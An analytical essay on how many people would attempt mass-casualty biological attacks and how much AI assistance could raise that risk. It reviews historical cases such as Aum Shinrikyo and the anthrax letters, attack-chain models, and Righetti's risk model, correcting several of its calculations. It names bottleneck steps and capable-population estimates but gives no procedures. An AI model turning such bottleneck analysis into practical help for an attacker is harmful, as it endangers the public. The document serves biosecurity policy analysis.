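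Other forecasts failed more clearly. *A review of the question of WMD terrorism* (2019) cites predictions by several public figures and scholars of a mass-casualty event within five or ten years. In 2007 the physicist Richard Garwin put the chance of a nuclear explosion in an American or European city at 20 per cent a year. Mueller and Stewart calculate that this implied a 91 per cent chance of at least one explosion by 2018. The Harvard scholar Graham Allison wrote in 2004 that a nuclear terrorist attack on America within a decade was more likely than not "on the current path". That qualification makes his forecast harder to judge, because governments could have changed the path by guarding nuclear material better, as he wanted them to.

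These were all forecasts of successful attacks, which depend on N multiplied by P. They would have failed if almost nobody tried, or if many people tried but hardly any could succeed. Bergen favours the second explanation, blaming high barriers for the poor results. Mueller believes both. According to a reply from Harvard's Belfer Center, he claims that analysts have exaggerated terrorists' nuclear intent as well as their capability. The failed forecasts are good evidence against the view that catastrophe was imminent, but they can't show how many people wanted one.

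### How small a minority is enough

The argument from weapon choice describes typical attackers, but N for a pandemic depends on the exceptions. Suppose 10,000 people around the world set out each year to kill strangers, and 99.9 per cent of them prefer guns, bombs or vehicles. If each of the remaining ten had a 2 per cent chance of success, there would be one successful attack every five years on average. If 99.99 per cent preferred ordinary weapons, there would be one every fifty years. No study of terrorists' habits could distinguish between those two percentages, yet the expected harm differs by a factor of ten.

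Mueller and Stewart reply that extreme events are often aberrations, as the attacks of 2001 have been so far, and that uneven data can still support sensible analysis. They note that tornado deaths can vary twentyfold from year to year. But meteorologists have many tornadoes to study, while the CBRN record contains only a handful of serious attempts at mass killing. Broekaert and Clarke, writing for the Hudson Institute about the Islamic State, find that AI makes the worst scenarios more severe but has only a moderate effect on more likely ones, such as propaganda and ordinary planning. An analyst could accept everything Mueller says about typical terrorists and still worry about the worst scenarios.

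Bergen does worry about them, and he points out that militants are often educated enough to make use of AI and synthetic biology. In a 2006 study of 79 jihadists behind five major attacks, he and Swati Pandey found that more than half had attended university, and that more than half of those had scientific or technical degrees. He ends with the economist Thomas Schelling's warning against a tendency "to confuse the unfamiliar with the improbable".

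Olvera limits her claim to the present, writing that AI doesn't "yet" change the calculation much for someone who wants to cause harm. If pathogens that affected only people of a certain ancestry or sex ever became feasible, they would weaken the objection that nobody can aim a virus. Automated laboratories could reduce the skill an attacker needs, and economic upheaval could leave more people angry enough to consider a mass-casualty weapon.

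## The view that more people would try if they could

Attempts could also be rare because these weapons are hard to make. On this view, some people want to kill on a huge scale, but hardly any of them have the training, so they drop the idea or never take it seriously. The small number of past attempts would then be due as much to lack of skill as to lack of intent, and N could rise if the skill became easy to get.

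Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the kind of safety commitments AI companies have adopted, makes this argument in an appendix to the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024). He writes that only a small share of people have the expertise to develop a given chemical or biological weapon, and even fewer also want to. He cites testimony to the US Congress that about 30,000 people could assemble any influenza virus whose genome is public, but warns that others might put the number lower.

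In Asterisk's interview *How to Prevent the Next Pandemic*, the biologist Kevin Esvelt gives the same figure as a minimum. But he adds that nobody at the time knew of a virus that would start a new pandemic if released. He argues that if researchers identified one that could kill more than several million people and published it, they would give those 30,000 people something as lethal as a nuclear weapon. So the number of people able to start a pandemic depends on what scientists have published as well as on laboratory skill, and may have been close to zero until now.

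### People who wished for mass death

The argument depends on there being people who want mass death but lack the means, and the philosopher Émile Torres has looked for them. In *Who would destroy the world?* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2016), Torres complained that scholars had said little about who might actually use dangerous technologies. Torres compares a world A, where nearly everyone has access to many weapons that could destroy the world, with a world B, where a quarter of the population has access to the only such weapon. A is still the better place to live if nobody there would ever use a weapon and a few people in B would.

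Torres followed this with two papers in 2018. According to *Who shapes global risk*, Torres tried to catalogue every kind of person or group that might destroy the world, on purpose or by accident. The deliberate kinds include religious groups that expect an apocalypse, radical environmentalists, and lone killers who hate humanity. Eric Harris, one of the two students who murdered 13 people at Columbine High School in Colorado in 1999, belongs to the last kind. He wrote in his journal that all of mankind should die. The pair had planted home-made bombs in the cafeteria that could have killed hundreds of people but failed to go off.

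Harris wanted to kill far more people than his skills allowed, as the argument predicts. But he attacked anyway, so better skills might have meant his attack was counted as a mass-casualty attempt instead of a school shooting, without adding to the total number of attackers.

In *Maniacs, Misanthropes, and Omnicidal Terrorists*, Torres (2023) revisited the catalogue with historical examples in each category. These examples show that such people exist, but not how many there are. Expressing a wish for human extinction in a journal or an online post is also not an attempt. Posting takes little effort, and someone can hold such a view for decades without taking any step towards acting on it.

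Jeff Kaufman, who works on detecting engineered pandemics, explains in *Out-of-distribution Bioattacks* (2023) why the most dangerous of these people might be missing from lists of past attacks. Terrorists use fear as a political tool, so even a small attack can serve them. For someone who believes that the planet would be better off without humans, or who wants to end all suffering, a small attack would cause pain without bringing their goal any closer. Kaufman expects such people to try only once they have a decent chance of killing everyone.

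If Kaufman is right, analysts who extrapolate from past attacks are making the mistake that *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) calls the Lucretius problem, which is inferring future risks only from past experience. But the record of past attacks can neither support nor refute his argument, because we would see no attacks by people who would try if they could, whether there were ten of them or ten thousand.

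### How AI would join the two groups

Karnofsky worries that a future AI system could do the job of an expert adviser. A human specialist might be able to guide a novice remotely by exchanging pictures and video, and a capable enough system could do the same for anyone with access to it. Researchers were still testing this claim when he wrote. The attacker he has in mind has a college education and perhaps $50,000 and six months to spend, but no deep expertise. Many violent people don't fit that description, so many of those willing to attempt an attack would still be unable to carry it out, even with such a system. Karnofsky also notes that controls on key materials, such as synthetic DNA, might put these weapons out of reach even for people with expert advice.

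Amodei, in *The Adolescence of Technology*, says the process would be like technical support lasting weeks or months. He writes that Anthropic's measurements in mid-2025 suggested that AI was perhaps doubling or tripling the chance of success in several relevant areas.

A trial by the nonprofit Active Site, described in Transformer, appears to suggest the opposite. Active Site gave 153 novices a set of biology laboratory tasks, with either a leading AI system from mid-2025 or only the internet to help them. Between 5 and 7 per cent of each group completed the three core tasks, and the AI made no significant difference. But if the groups were about the same size, only four or five people in each succeeded, so the trial could easily have missed a doubling of the success rate.

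### Aum Shinrikyo

Aum Shinrikyo is the clearest case of a group that wanted mass death and lacked the skill to cause it with biological weapons. One of the cult's scientists, Seiichi Endo, had studied virology at Kyoto University and tried to produce both anthrax and Ebola, according to Amodei, who mistakenly calls him the cult's leader. The leader was Shoko Asahara. In July 1993, members released anthrax bacteria from the roof of an eight-storey building in Tokyo. The release caused no casualties, according to *How to solve AI biosecurity*, and nobody recognised it as an attack at the time.

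Even when the cult turned to sarin and attacked the Tokyo subway, it fell well short of its plan. David Manheim, a biosecurity researcher, told Transformer that the cult's members never worked out where and how to release the sarin. Transformer estimates that the original plan could have killed hundreds of people, possibly thousands.

Aum shows that strong intent, money and a trained virologist were not enough for a catastrophic attack in the 1990s. But the cult tried repeatedly, so it is already counted in N, and better advice would have raised only P. Aum is therefore only indirect evidence that more people would try if they could. Few groups are as rich or as stubborn, and others may have looked at the same obstacles and never started. Those groups would be the missing attackers, and they leave little evidence.

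In a book summarised by Eukaryote Writes Blog, Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley examines Aum alongside the American, Soviet, Iraqi and South African weapons programmes, which yielded little of military use despite enormous spending. She blames these failures, including Aum's, on secrecy, poor organisation and the difficulty of passing on practical know-how. An AI system might supply some of the know-how, but it would do less for a group whose members hide their failures from one another. A lone attacker with an AI adviser would avoid that problem but would have nobody to share the work with.

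### The anthrax letters

The 2001 anthrax letters are almost the reverse of the Aum case. They killed five people and made 17 others ill. *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* (2017) cites a list of 42 bioterrorism incidents between 1972 and 2014, of which only the letters killed anyone. The FBI held Bruce Ivins responsible, but he died in 2008 and no court tested the case against him.

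If the FBI was right, the only fatal attack on that list came from someone who had spent decades acquiring the skill. That is good evidence that skill limits who can kill with a biological weapon.

The anthrax letters are poor evidence that skilled people want mass death. Anthrax doesn't spread from person to person, so the letters could never have started an epidemic, and some of them told the reader to take penicillin. Whoever sent them seems to have wanted fear or attention more than to kill as many people as possible. Both cases fit the claim that the skill to cause mass death and the wish to do so have rarely occurred together, since Aum had the wish but not enough skill, and Ivins apparently had the skill but not the wish. But two cases are too few to tell whether this is because the skill is rare or because the wish is.

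### Many weak actors and few strong ones

Sandberg and Nelson (2020), in *Who Should We Fear More*, ask whether the greater danger comes from the many people with few resources or the small number with a lot. They model an attack as a series of independent steps that must all succeed. Power is distributed among actors according to a power law, so weak actors vastly outnumber strong ones. An actor's chance of completing a step rises with power along an S-shaped curve, from close to zero for the weakest to close to one for the strongest.

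*Who Should We Fear More* finds that if an attack does happen, a strong actor probably carried it out, even though weak actors are far more numerous. When an attack takes many steps, weak actors' lower chance of success at each step compounds. As the number of steps falls, weak actors can quickly become the more likely source.

A simplified example shows why. Suppose there are ten strong actors, who complete any given step 90 per cent of the time, and 10,000 weak ones, who complete it 20 per cent of the time. Everyone tries once.

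| Steps in the chain | Expected successes by 10 strong actors | Expected successes by 10,000 weak actors | Weak actors' share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 4.8 | 0.13 | 3% |
| 5 | 5.9 | 3.2 | 35% |
| 3 | 7.3 | 80 | 92% |

Removing four steps raises the strong actors' successes by about half and multiplies the weak actors' successes by more than 600.

A single very hard step can undo this. If weak actors complete one of the three remaining steps only once in a thousand tries, their expected successes fall from 80 to 0.4, and their share falls to 5 per cent. If growing a virus, for example, stays hard for novices whatever an AI system tells them, making the other steps easier will add few successes. Montague (2023) points out that Sandberg and Nelson acknowledged this problem, but overstates their result by crediting them with the view that weak actors already pose most of the danger.

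AI can have a similar effect by making steps easier without removing any. Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues (2026), in *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk*, divide an attack into seven steps and judge that ESM3, a protein-design model, could make four of them easier. They treat this as shortening the chain. In the example, doubling the weak actors' odds on four of the seven steps would multiply their successes by 16, from 0.13 to about 2. Qureshi and colleagues say that their ratings are subjective and cite other researchers who doubt that such models add much real-world risk.

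The first of their seven steps, forming the intention to attack, isn't among the four. My example likewise assumes that all 10,010 actors try once, however long the chain is. The model therefore shows who would succeed, which affects P. It gives a larger N only if we also assume that people notice the chain getting easier and decide to start.

The mix of sophisticated and unsophisticated attackers also affects what scientists can safely publish. *Information Hazards in Biotechnology* (2018) argues that if the only likely attackers are a few sophisticated groups, sharing easily discovered facts does little harm, because those groups probably know them already. If there are many unsophisticated attackers, publicising even those facts can be risky. Nelson herself has since written, with Rebecca Hersman, that the focus on a "lone wolf virus terrorist" leaves states and terrorist groups under-examined,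 in a passage Mauroni quotes in *The Continued Overreaction to AI and Biotech*.

### Skilled people who never attack

American universities award nearly 10,000 doctorates in the biological and biomedical sciences every year, but biological attacks remain extremely rare. In an interview with Transformer, Steph Batalis of Georgetown University concluded that having the skills doesn't necessarily lead someone to want to use them. If trained people almost never attack, perhaps people who newly gain the ability wouldn't either.

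How much this proves depends on how many trained people could have caused a catastrophe. Suppose that 30,000 people had that ability for 20 years, which makes 600,000 person-years. If one in a million of them tried each year, we should expect 0.6 attempts, and the chance of seeing none is 55 per cent. Yet the same rate among 20 million newly capable people would produce 20 attempts a year. If a million people had the ability for those 20 years, we should have expected 20 attempts already, and seeing none would be strong evidence that the rate is lower. Esvelt's point about unknown viruses supports the smaller number, at least for pandemics.

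Trained people may also be unusually peaceful. Amodei suggests that ability and motive are negatively correlated, because someone who could release a plague probably has a doctorate, a promising career and a lot to lose. If so, we can infer little from biologists' good record about how everyone else would behave.

Studies that find many terrorists to be well educated seem to contradict Amodei. He answers that if an attack requires great ability, the people who succeed will be able even if most of those willing to try are not. This is a fair reply to Bergen's figures, which cover jihadists behind five major attacks. It is less convincing against START's Actor Database, which also includes people whose plots failed. Most of the people in it whose education is known had been to university. Kaufman suspects that the wish for human extinction is more common among serious, engineering-minded people,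 which would make the correlation between ability and willingness positive for the group that worries him most. Neither he nor Amodei offers data on the general population.

Amodei thinks the best objection to his own argument is that violent people may not use what AI offers. Many disturbed people lack the patience for a project that takes months, and a virus doesn't suit many killers' military fantasies. He also observes that killers copy one another. Serial killing was common in the 1970s and 1980s, and mass shootings became more common later. He knows of no change in technology that explains the shift.

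He considers this "very flimsy protection". Fashions in killing can change again, and ideological terrorists such as the 2001 hijackers have been patient. Even a rare motive needs to appear only once among millions of people over several years. But he would bet against attacks starting as soon as they become widely possible. If he is right, a few years without attacks after AI systems reach this level would not show that few people are willing to attack.

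## The view that reference classes can give a usable rate

People already have the means to commit other rare and extreme crimes, such as shooting strangers in a crowd, plotting against a president or, if they are pilots, deliberately crashing an airliner. Researchers have counted these crimes. If fewer people are tempted to start an epidemic than to commit any one of these crimes, the counts put a ceiling on N even before any biological attack has occurred.

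Righetti built his model of epidemic attacks by lone actors partly on comparisons of this kind. He doesn't claim they are precise, and his 90 per cent range for how often science graduates would attempt such an attack spans a factor of 100. But AI companies and governments have to decide on safeguards anyway, and he thinks an explicit guess that others can criticize is more useful to them than an unstated one.

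### Six numbers multiplied together

Righetti multiplies six parameters to get the expected deaths per year. In the model, a lone actor is one person, or a group of up to five, acting without direction from a terrorist organisation or a state, and an epidemic is an outbreak of a transmissible disease that causes more than 10,000 excess deaths within three years.

| Parameter | Meaning | Value for science graduates |
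|---|---|---|
| A, actors | People with this education who could pay for the equipment | 20 million |
| L, laboratory success | Share who could make a known virus such as influenza | 1% |
| O, operational success | Share of those who could also get the DNA, avoid the police and release the virus | 26% |
| R, radicalisation | Share who would try in a given year | 0.03 per million |
| E, escalation | Chance that a release kills at least 10,000 people | 20% |
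| D, damage | Average deaths if it does | 2.5 million |

In terms of the risk product, N is A × R, P is L × O × E, and h is D.

Righetti counts something as an attempt only if someone put a month of effort into it, because the laboratory procedure for building a virus from its genetic sequence takes at least that long.

He runs the calculation for three groups: about 150,000 people with doctorates in laboratory biology, 20 million with bachelor's degrees in science, technology, engineering or mathematics, and 200 million others.

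### From 20 million graduates to one attacker

About 435,000 Americans earn a bachelor's degree in these subjects each year. Righetti counts 25 years' worth of them, after allowing for smaller classes in the past and skills that fade, which makes about 11 million people. He estimates that 60 per cent could afford a home laboratory, which might cost $10,000 to $100,000. He then multiplies by 3.5 to cover the whole world, which gives 23 million, and rounds this to 20 million.

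The chance of laboratory success depends on how long people keep trying. Righetti looked at past bomb plots and biological plots, asked forecasters, and checked the result against how quickly people abandon diets and New Year's resolutions. He concluded that about half of would-be attackers drop out each time the length of the effort doubles. Of 100 people who put in one month, 32 would reach three months, 16 would reach six and eight would reach a year. The median respondent to his survey gave a graduate a 0.8 per cent chance of success after three months, 3.5 per cent after six and 7 per cent after twelve. Weighting these chances by the number of people who last that long gives about 1 per cent overall. People who persist for at least a year account for 63 per cent of the successes, so an AI system would have to speed novices up a great deal to help most of those who try.

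One of his starting points for operational success is START's event database, in which 10 of 48 individuals who sought a biological agent obtained one. He adjusts upwards because anyone who has managed the laboratory work is probably unusually capable. He gives the result as 50 per cent in the text, 26 per cent in most tables and 33 per cent in the summary. The choice of figure changes the graduates' risk by a factor of two at most. Some tables also label this row as the share who would be caught, which is the reverse.

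One per cent of 20 million is 200,000 people, and 26 per cent of those is 52,000. If 0.03 per million of them try each year, we should expect one capable attacker from this group about every 640 years. Righetti puts the chance that a released virus causes an epidemic at roughly 20 per cent, based on a 40 per cent chance that any published design could cause one, a 50 per cent chance that the attacker picks such a design, and an 80 per cent chance that it then spreads. At that rate, this group would cause one epidemic about every 3,200 years.

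Righetti's own figures differ somewhat from these because he used a Monte Carlo simulation, which draws each parameter at random from its range many thousands of times. He reports 100,000 capable graduates and a 0.1 per cent yearly chance of an attack by one of them. The simulation is probably also why his three groups add up to 171,000 capable people but his stated total is 89,000. Averages are well above medians for skewed ranges like these, and he seems to report some of each.

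The biologists contribute more to the estimated risk than the graduates, although the graduates outnumber them by more than a hundred to one. Righetti gives biologists a 20 per cent chance of laboratory success, a 67 per cent chance of operational success and an attempt rate of 0.3 per million, ten times the graduates' rate. He gives everyone else an attempt rate of 0.01 per million. Multiplying these figures through makes biologists about three-quarters of all capable attackers, and gives a 0.16 per cent chance of an epidemic each year from the three groups together. Righetti reports 0.15 per cent, with a 90 per cent range from 0.02 to 1.4 per cent, and converts this into about 2,000 expected deaths a year.

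So most of the baseline risk depends on the biologists' attempt rate, which none of Righetti's counts of past cases measures directly. He argues that biologists are more aware that such a weapon is possible and more likely to succeed in making one, citing the case of Bruce Ivins. Four reviewers of his model suggested that technically trained people are less likely to turn to violence, and two suggested the opposite.

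### The reference classes for intent

For everyone else, Righetti compares several kinds of past case. The table converts each to the same unit, using his inputs.

| Reference class | Cases | Population and period | Per million person-years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individuals who sought a biological agent other than a toxin | 6.5 graduates | 21 million graduates, 30 years | 0.01 |
| Organisations that might have wanted a pandemic weapon | 2.5 | 21 million graduates, 55 years | 0.002 |
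| Plots against US presidents | 32 | 175 million US adults, 79 years | 0.002 |
| Murder-suicides by airline pilots | 6 | 333,000 pilots, 55 years | 0.3 |
| US mass shootings | 845 | 250 million US adults, 43 years | 0.08 |
| US mass shootings in public | 158 | 250 million US adults, 43 years | 0.015 |
| US serial killers, 1980s | 768 | 250 million US adults, 10 years | 0.3 |
| US serial killers, early 2010s | 117 | 250 million US adults, 10 years | 0.05 |
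| Extremist beliefs × rate of acting on them | 0.1 a year | 210 million US adults | 0.0005 |

The first class is the closest to the event in question, but its numerator and denominator don't describe the same people. Righetti assumes that half of the 13 individuals had an undergraduate education, which becomes a science degree in the main text, although only about a fifth of American bachelor's degrees are in the sciences. The 21 million graduates include only those who could afford a laboratory, while the 13 cases include people of any income. The calculation also uses today's number of graduates for all 30 years. If that number doubled over the period, the corrected rate would be about a third higher.

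In the main text, Righetti calculates the rate of 0.01 per million person-years differently, by assuming two cases in 30 years and writing this as 2 per 200 million person-years. But 20 million graduates over 30 years make 600 million person-years, which gives a rate of 0.003 per million.

Hadshar's estimate of 2.5 organisations fits the model even less well, because the calculation then divides a number of organisations by a number of individual graduates. Righetti also tried Torres's 15 case studies of people with some wish for mass death. He considered about three close enough and guessed that 0.5 to 3 people with science degrees would pursue an epidemic in 20 years, which gives a rate of 0.001 to 0.007 per million. His short list is Ted Kaczynski (the "Unabomber"), Aum's virologist Endo and the Columbine killer Eric Harris, and he adds Ivins to it. Endo belonged to a large group and Harris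 was still at school, so neither would count as a lone graduate.

#### Presidents, pilots and killers

Plots against presidents resemble epidemic terrorism in that both require a very unusual motive. Righetti took the 32 plots since the Second World War from a Wikipedia list, which omits undiscovered plots and covers only one country and one target at a time. In the appendix he correctly calculates one plot per 400 million person-years, but in the main text he writes "32 per 400M people-years" and rounds this to 0.1 per million. He had already divided by 32 to get the 400 million, so 0.1 is about forty times too high.

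Pilots are a useful comparison because they all already have the means to kill many people. Righetti counts six murder-suicides by commercial pilots since 1970, which is about one per three million pilot-years. But crashing an aircraft takes a few minutes, and he doubts that many of these pilots would have spent a month preparing. He also uses a recent number of pilots for the whole period, so the true rate is higher if there were fewer pilots in the past.

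Mass shootings are common enough to give a fairly stable rate, but of the 845 shootings, only the 158 public ones look much like an attack on strangers. Righetti cites an estimate that the American rate is four to six times that of the rest of the world, so using it in a worldwide model overstates the risk.

The figures for serial killers count only people whom police identified as having murdered on at least two separate occasions. The rate fell roughly sixfold in about three decades, so the estimate depends on which decade an analyst picks. Most such killers choose victims one at a time, which is very different from wanting to cause an epidemic.

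#### Beliefs multiplied by action

Righetti's belief-based estimate is that about 450,000 Americans hold apocalyptic, misanthropic or radical environmentalist beliefs that could justify causing an epidemic. He got this number by comparing forum sizes and internet search volumes for these beliefs with those for mainstream movements whose size is known from polls. Some forum members are surely joking, and many don't live in the United States.

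To estimate the share who would act on this belief, Righetti looked at jihadists, the far right and British environmental activists. Among Americans who hold extreme jihadist views, roughly one in 6,000 commits some extremist crime each year, and one in 115,000 kills someone. For environmental activists in Britain, the figures are one in 800 and one in 4.6 million. The rate of acting on a belief varies by a factor of more than 5,000, depending on the movement and on what counts as acting. Righetti chose a range from one in 6,000 to one in 600,000, and assumed that between 10 and 50 per cent of those who act would want a pandemic.

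The median result is one attempt in ten years among all American adults, or 0.0005 per million. The top of the 90 per cent range is about 300 times the bottom. Righetti considers the estimate a lower bound, because it covers only three ideologies and leaves out people who want to kill for no ideological reason.

#### Asking forecasters

Righetti also used a survey that he helped run with the Forecasting Research Institute. In it, 46 specialists and 22 "superforecasters", people with outstanding forecasting records, estimated what share of biologists and of non-experts would spend at least a month in 2026 trying to make an epidemic weapon that could kill more than 10,000 people. Their answers implied about one in 100,000 biologists and one in ten million non-experts.

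The first figure implies one or two attempts every year among 150,000 biologists. Two respondents' answers implied a rate of one in a thousand. If they meant biologists, that would be 150 would-be mass killers a year in that profession alone. Righetti calls some of the implied numbers absurd, suspects that some people misread the question, and treats the survey as an upper limit. That seems reasonable, because people find it hard to tell one in a million from one in a hundred million, and the survey didn't require them to multiply their answer by the size of the group.

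### With AI help

In the main AI scenario, a trial finds that AI raises the share of science graduates who can make influenza from 1 to 11 per cent, and a panel of security experts judges that AI helps graduates write a satisfactory attack plan. Righetti also raises the laboratory success rates of the other groups, to 40 per cent for biologists and 1 per cent for everyone else. The number of capable people grows from 89,000 to 981,000, and the yearly chance of an epidemic from 0.15 to 1.05 per cent. The risk grows proportionally less than the number of capable people because most of those added are not biologists, and Righetti assumes that non-biologists attempt attacks less often.

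He also doubles the attempt rates of the two less expert groups, to 0.06 and 0.02 per million, reasoning in a footnote that people who know AI greatly improves their odds might be more willing to try. He offers no data for the size of the increase. Without the doubling, simple multiplication gives a risk of about 0.7 per cent instead of 1.1.

Expected deaths rise from 2,000 to 14,000 a year. Valuing each life at $8.75 million, Righetti puts the increase at about $100 billion. Righetti concludes that such an AI system would meet OpenAI's definition of severe harm, which starts at thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars. In the summary on GovAI's website, Righetti instead gives a rise from 0.1 to 0.6 per cent and an increase of $120 billion, figures that may come from a different draft.

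Eleven reviewers, six specialists and five superforecasters, went through the model in March and April 2025 and entered their own numbers. Their median estimates were a 0.1 per cent yearly chance of an epidemic without AI and 0.6 per cent with it. Expected deaths rose from 2,000 to 8,000. The six specialists alone put the chance at 0.2 per cent without AI and 0.6 per cent with it. Reviewers disagreed so much that some of their 90 per cent ranges didn't overlap.

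The agreement between the reviewers' medians and Righetti's own figures gives less support than independent agreement would, because the reviewers had read a draft containing his estimates and reasoning. He acknowledges that this could have anchored them. Respondents to the larger survey had not seen his estimates, and their medians were higher, at about 0.3 and 2 per cent. He thinks this is partly because they may have included laboratory accidents.

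### Recomputing the risk with the lower rates

The appendix gives the correct presidential figure and a best guess for intent. Righetti gets the best guess by averaging the crime-based and belief-based estimates, which yields one attempt per billion person-years, with a range from one in 50 million to one in five billion. He writes that this means one attempt every 25 years among 20 million graduates, but the correct figure is one every 50 years. The main text's rate of 0.03 per million person-years is thirty times higher and implies an attempt by a graduate every 20 months.

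Righetti doesn't explain how he got from the reference classes to 0.03. It is about the geometric mean of the 0.01 he took from CBRN cases and the mistaken 0.1 he took from presidential plots. If he chose it that way, correcting the second figure to 0.0025 would lower the mean to 0.005.

The table below, calculated from his central values, shows how much the lower rates matter. He doesn't report these results. The AI column keeps his assumption that intent doubles in the two less expert groups.

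| Attempts per million graduates a year | Rates for the other groups | Yearly chance of an epidemic | With AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03 (main text) | As in the main text | 0.16% | 1.1% |
| 0.0025 (presidential plots) | Lowered by the same factor | 0.014% | 0.09% |
| 0.001 (appendix's best guess) | Lowered by the same factor | 0.005% | 0.04% |
| 0.001 (appendix's best guess) | Biologists unchanged, others lowered | 0.12% | 0.27% |

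If all three groups try thirty times less often, the baseline falls from one epidemic in about 600 years to one in about 18,000. AI would then add about 400 expected deaths a year, valued at $3.5 billion, instead of 12,000. That harm would no longer meet OpenAI's definition of severe. If the biologists' rate stays at 0.3 per million, as in the last row, the baseline hardly changes, but AI roughly doubles the risk instead of multiplying it by seven.

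The main text's rate of 0.03 could still be right. Righetti believes that the public record misses many attempts, and the median range given by the superforecasters who reviewed his model was about three times higher than his. But anyone who uses 0.03 is relying more on those judgements than on the reference classes, most of which suggest a lower rate once the arithmetic is corrected.

### How many people are able

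Olvera collected two American estimates, 6,000 to 10,000 and 40 to 70, that can be compared with the model's 89,000 capable people. Matthew Sharkey of the research organisation RAND gave the higher estimate. He started with about 100,000 biology faculty and doctoral students, and assumed that 75 per cent can do molecular cloning, that 20 to 30 per cent of those have access to the cell-culture equipment needed for a virus like influenza, and that a third of the remainder would work out the method from published protocols. Applying all three filters gives 5,000 to 7,500, so he or Olvera may have skipped the first one. Including people in industry could multiply his estimate by 1.5 to 3.

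Michael Montague, another biosecurity specialist, started with a larger group of 400,000 to 700,000 people, including technicians and scientists in industry, but excluded a larger share of them. He assumed that one person in ten knows how to "boot up" a virus, that is, get an assembled genome to produce live virus. He also assumed that one laboratory in ten has suitable equipment, and that only one person in a hundred could use a laboratory unsupervised for the hundreds of days required. Sharkey and Montague disagreed mainly about how hard it is to boot up a virus and whether anyone would notice a colleague working at night.

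If American graduates are as likely to be capable as Righetti assumes graduates in general are, his 89,000 includes about 25,000 Americans. That falls within Sharkey's range once industry is included, but the two estimates cover different people. Only about a quarter of Righetti's total, or some 6,000 Americans, are biologists, and the rest would have to succeed in laboratories they had bought and set up themselves. Sharkey and Montague count only people who can already use a professional laboratory.

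Scaling Montague's count up to the world in the same way gives 140 to 245 people. Even if all of them had the biologists' attempt rate, the yearly chance of an epidemic would be about 0.001 per cent, less than a hundredth of Righetti's baseline. Disagreement over who could cause an epidemic can therefore change the estimate as much as disagreement over who would try.

The figure of 30,000 capable people used by Esvelt and Karnofsky appears to come from a similar calculation. According to Righetti, Esvelt estimates that at least 500 people a year earn a suitable doctorate in the United States, counts 20 years of graduates, and assumes that the country accounts for a third of the world total. Multiplying 500 by 20 and then by three gives 30,000. Righetti started with more people and then applied a success rate, but Esvelt did not reduce the number for people who would fail in practice.

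### Choosing a reference class

A rate per million person-years is easier to judge when converted into an expected number of cases. At 32 plots per 400 million person-years, 175 million American adults would produce 14 plots against the president every year, but the list has only 32 in almost eighty years.

The model's final rates can be checked the same way. They imply 0.6 attempts a year by graduates, two by the less educated and very few by biologists, or about 2.6 a year worldwide. START's event database has 13 individuals who sought a biological agent other than a toxin in about 32 years, or 0.4 a year, and some of them surely didn't want an epidemic. The appendix's rate of one in a billion implies 0.2 a year, which fits the record better. For the model's final rates to be right, the database must be missing at least five out of six attempts. That is possible, since some specialists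 told Righetti that ricin cases in the United States are more than thirty times as common as public reports suggest.

The people in the numerator also have to come from the population in the denominator. Hadshar's count of organisations shouldn't be divided by the number of individual graduates, and a count of attackers of any income shouldn't be divided by the number of people with $10,000 to spare. When the data can't support a rate for a narrow group, as with the 13 cases where the attacker's education is unknown about half the time, it is safer to calculate a rate for all adults and state separately how much more often graduates are thought to try.

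A good reference class should match the catastrophic attack in the effort required and in people's access to the means. Most of the record on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) attacks is a poor match because people who lack a weapon can't show how often they would use one. Pilots have the means to crash a plane deliberately, but doing so takes no persistence. Plots against presidents may come closest, because guns are easy to get in America and attacking a guarded target takes some planning.

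Most of these crimes work better as upper limits than as estimates. Righetti writes that epidemic terrorism is probably more than ten times rarer than any of the violent crimes he lists. Since those include public mass shootings, its rate would be below 0.0015 per million. But his main text gives graduates a rate of 0.03 per million, twice the rate at which American adults carry out public mass shootings. The two rates aren't fully comparable, because the model's attempts include people who prepared for a month and then gave up or were caught, while the count of shootings excludes them. An analyst who thinks this difference justifies 0.03 should estimate its size.

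## The view that the record is too thin to fix a rate

Two countries could face the same risk of a catastrophic attack and have different histories, because a rare event may, by chance, happen twice, once or not at all in a few decades. Some analysts think the record is therefore compatible with almost any rate. Many of them also doubt that a longer record would help much, since attackers adapt to defences.

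### What an empty record can show

Statisticians usually start from the Poisson model. It assumes that events happen at a constant average rate, λ, and that one event makes the next neither more nor less likely. The chance of exactly k events in T years is then

Pr(k) = (λT)^k × e^(−λT) / k!

where e is about 2.718 and k! is the product of the whole numbers from 1 to k. For no events, the formula reduces to e^(−λT). A rate of 2 per cent a year means one expected attack in 50 years, and the chance of seeing none in that time is 37 per cent.

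Suppose nobody has attempted a particular kind of attack in 50 years. If the true rate were 6 per cent a year, we would expect three attempts in that time, and the chance of seeing none would be only 5 per cent. So an analyst can rule out rates above 6 per cent a year at 95 per cent confidence. Because three expected events always leave a 5 per cent chance of none, the upper limit is three divided by the number of years without an event, which is known as the rule of three. The rule gives no lower limit, because an attack that people attempt once in ten thousand years would almost certainly leave the same empty record.

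Turning the empty record into a best estimate takes a further assumption. In Bayesian statistics, that assumption is the prior, which describes how plausible each rate seemed before the analyst looked at the record. The analyst then updates the prior with the data. The most convenient prior for a Poisson rate is a gamma distribution with two parameters, r and s, which act like r imaginary events in s imaginary years. After k real events in T real years, the average of the updated distribution is (r + k) / (s + T).

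Two standard priors are meant to add as little information as possible. The uniform prior treats every rate as equally likely and has r = 1 and s = 0. The Jeffreys prior has r = 0.5 and s = 0, and statisticians like it because the results don't depend on whether they work in events per year or years per event. After 50 years with no events, the uniform prior gives a rate of 1/50, or 2 per cent a year, and the Jeffreys prior gives 0.5/50, or 1 per cent. The expected harm therefore differs by a factor of two depending on which prior is used, and that choice isn't based on any evidence about terrorism.

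The choice of prior matters even more when the prior reflects a real opinion. After half a century of evidence, an analyst whose prior was equivalent to seeing one attack in ten years estimates a rate of 1.7 per cent a year, while one whose prior was equivalent to seeing one attack in a thousand years estimates 0.1 per cent. The gap between their estimates has shrunk from a factor of 100 to a factor of just over 17.

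### How much a few events help

Two events in 30 years give an estimated rate of about 7 per cent a year, but the exact 95 per cent interval runs from 0.8 to 24 per cent. The lower limit is the rate at which two or more events in 30 years would have a 2.5 per cent chance, and the upper limit is the rate at which two or fewer would have that same chance.

| Events in 30 years | Simple rate per year | 95% interval | Upper limit divided by lower |
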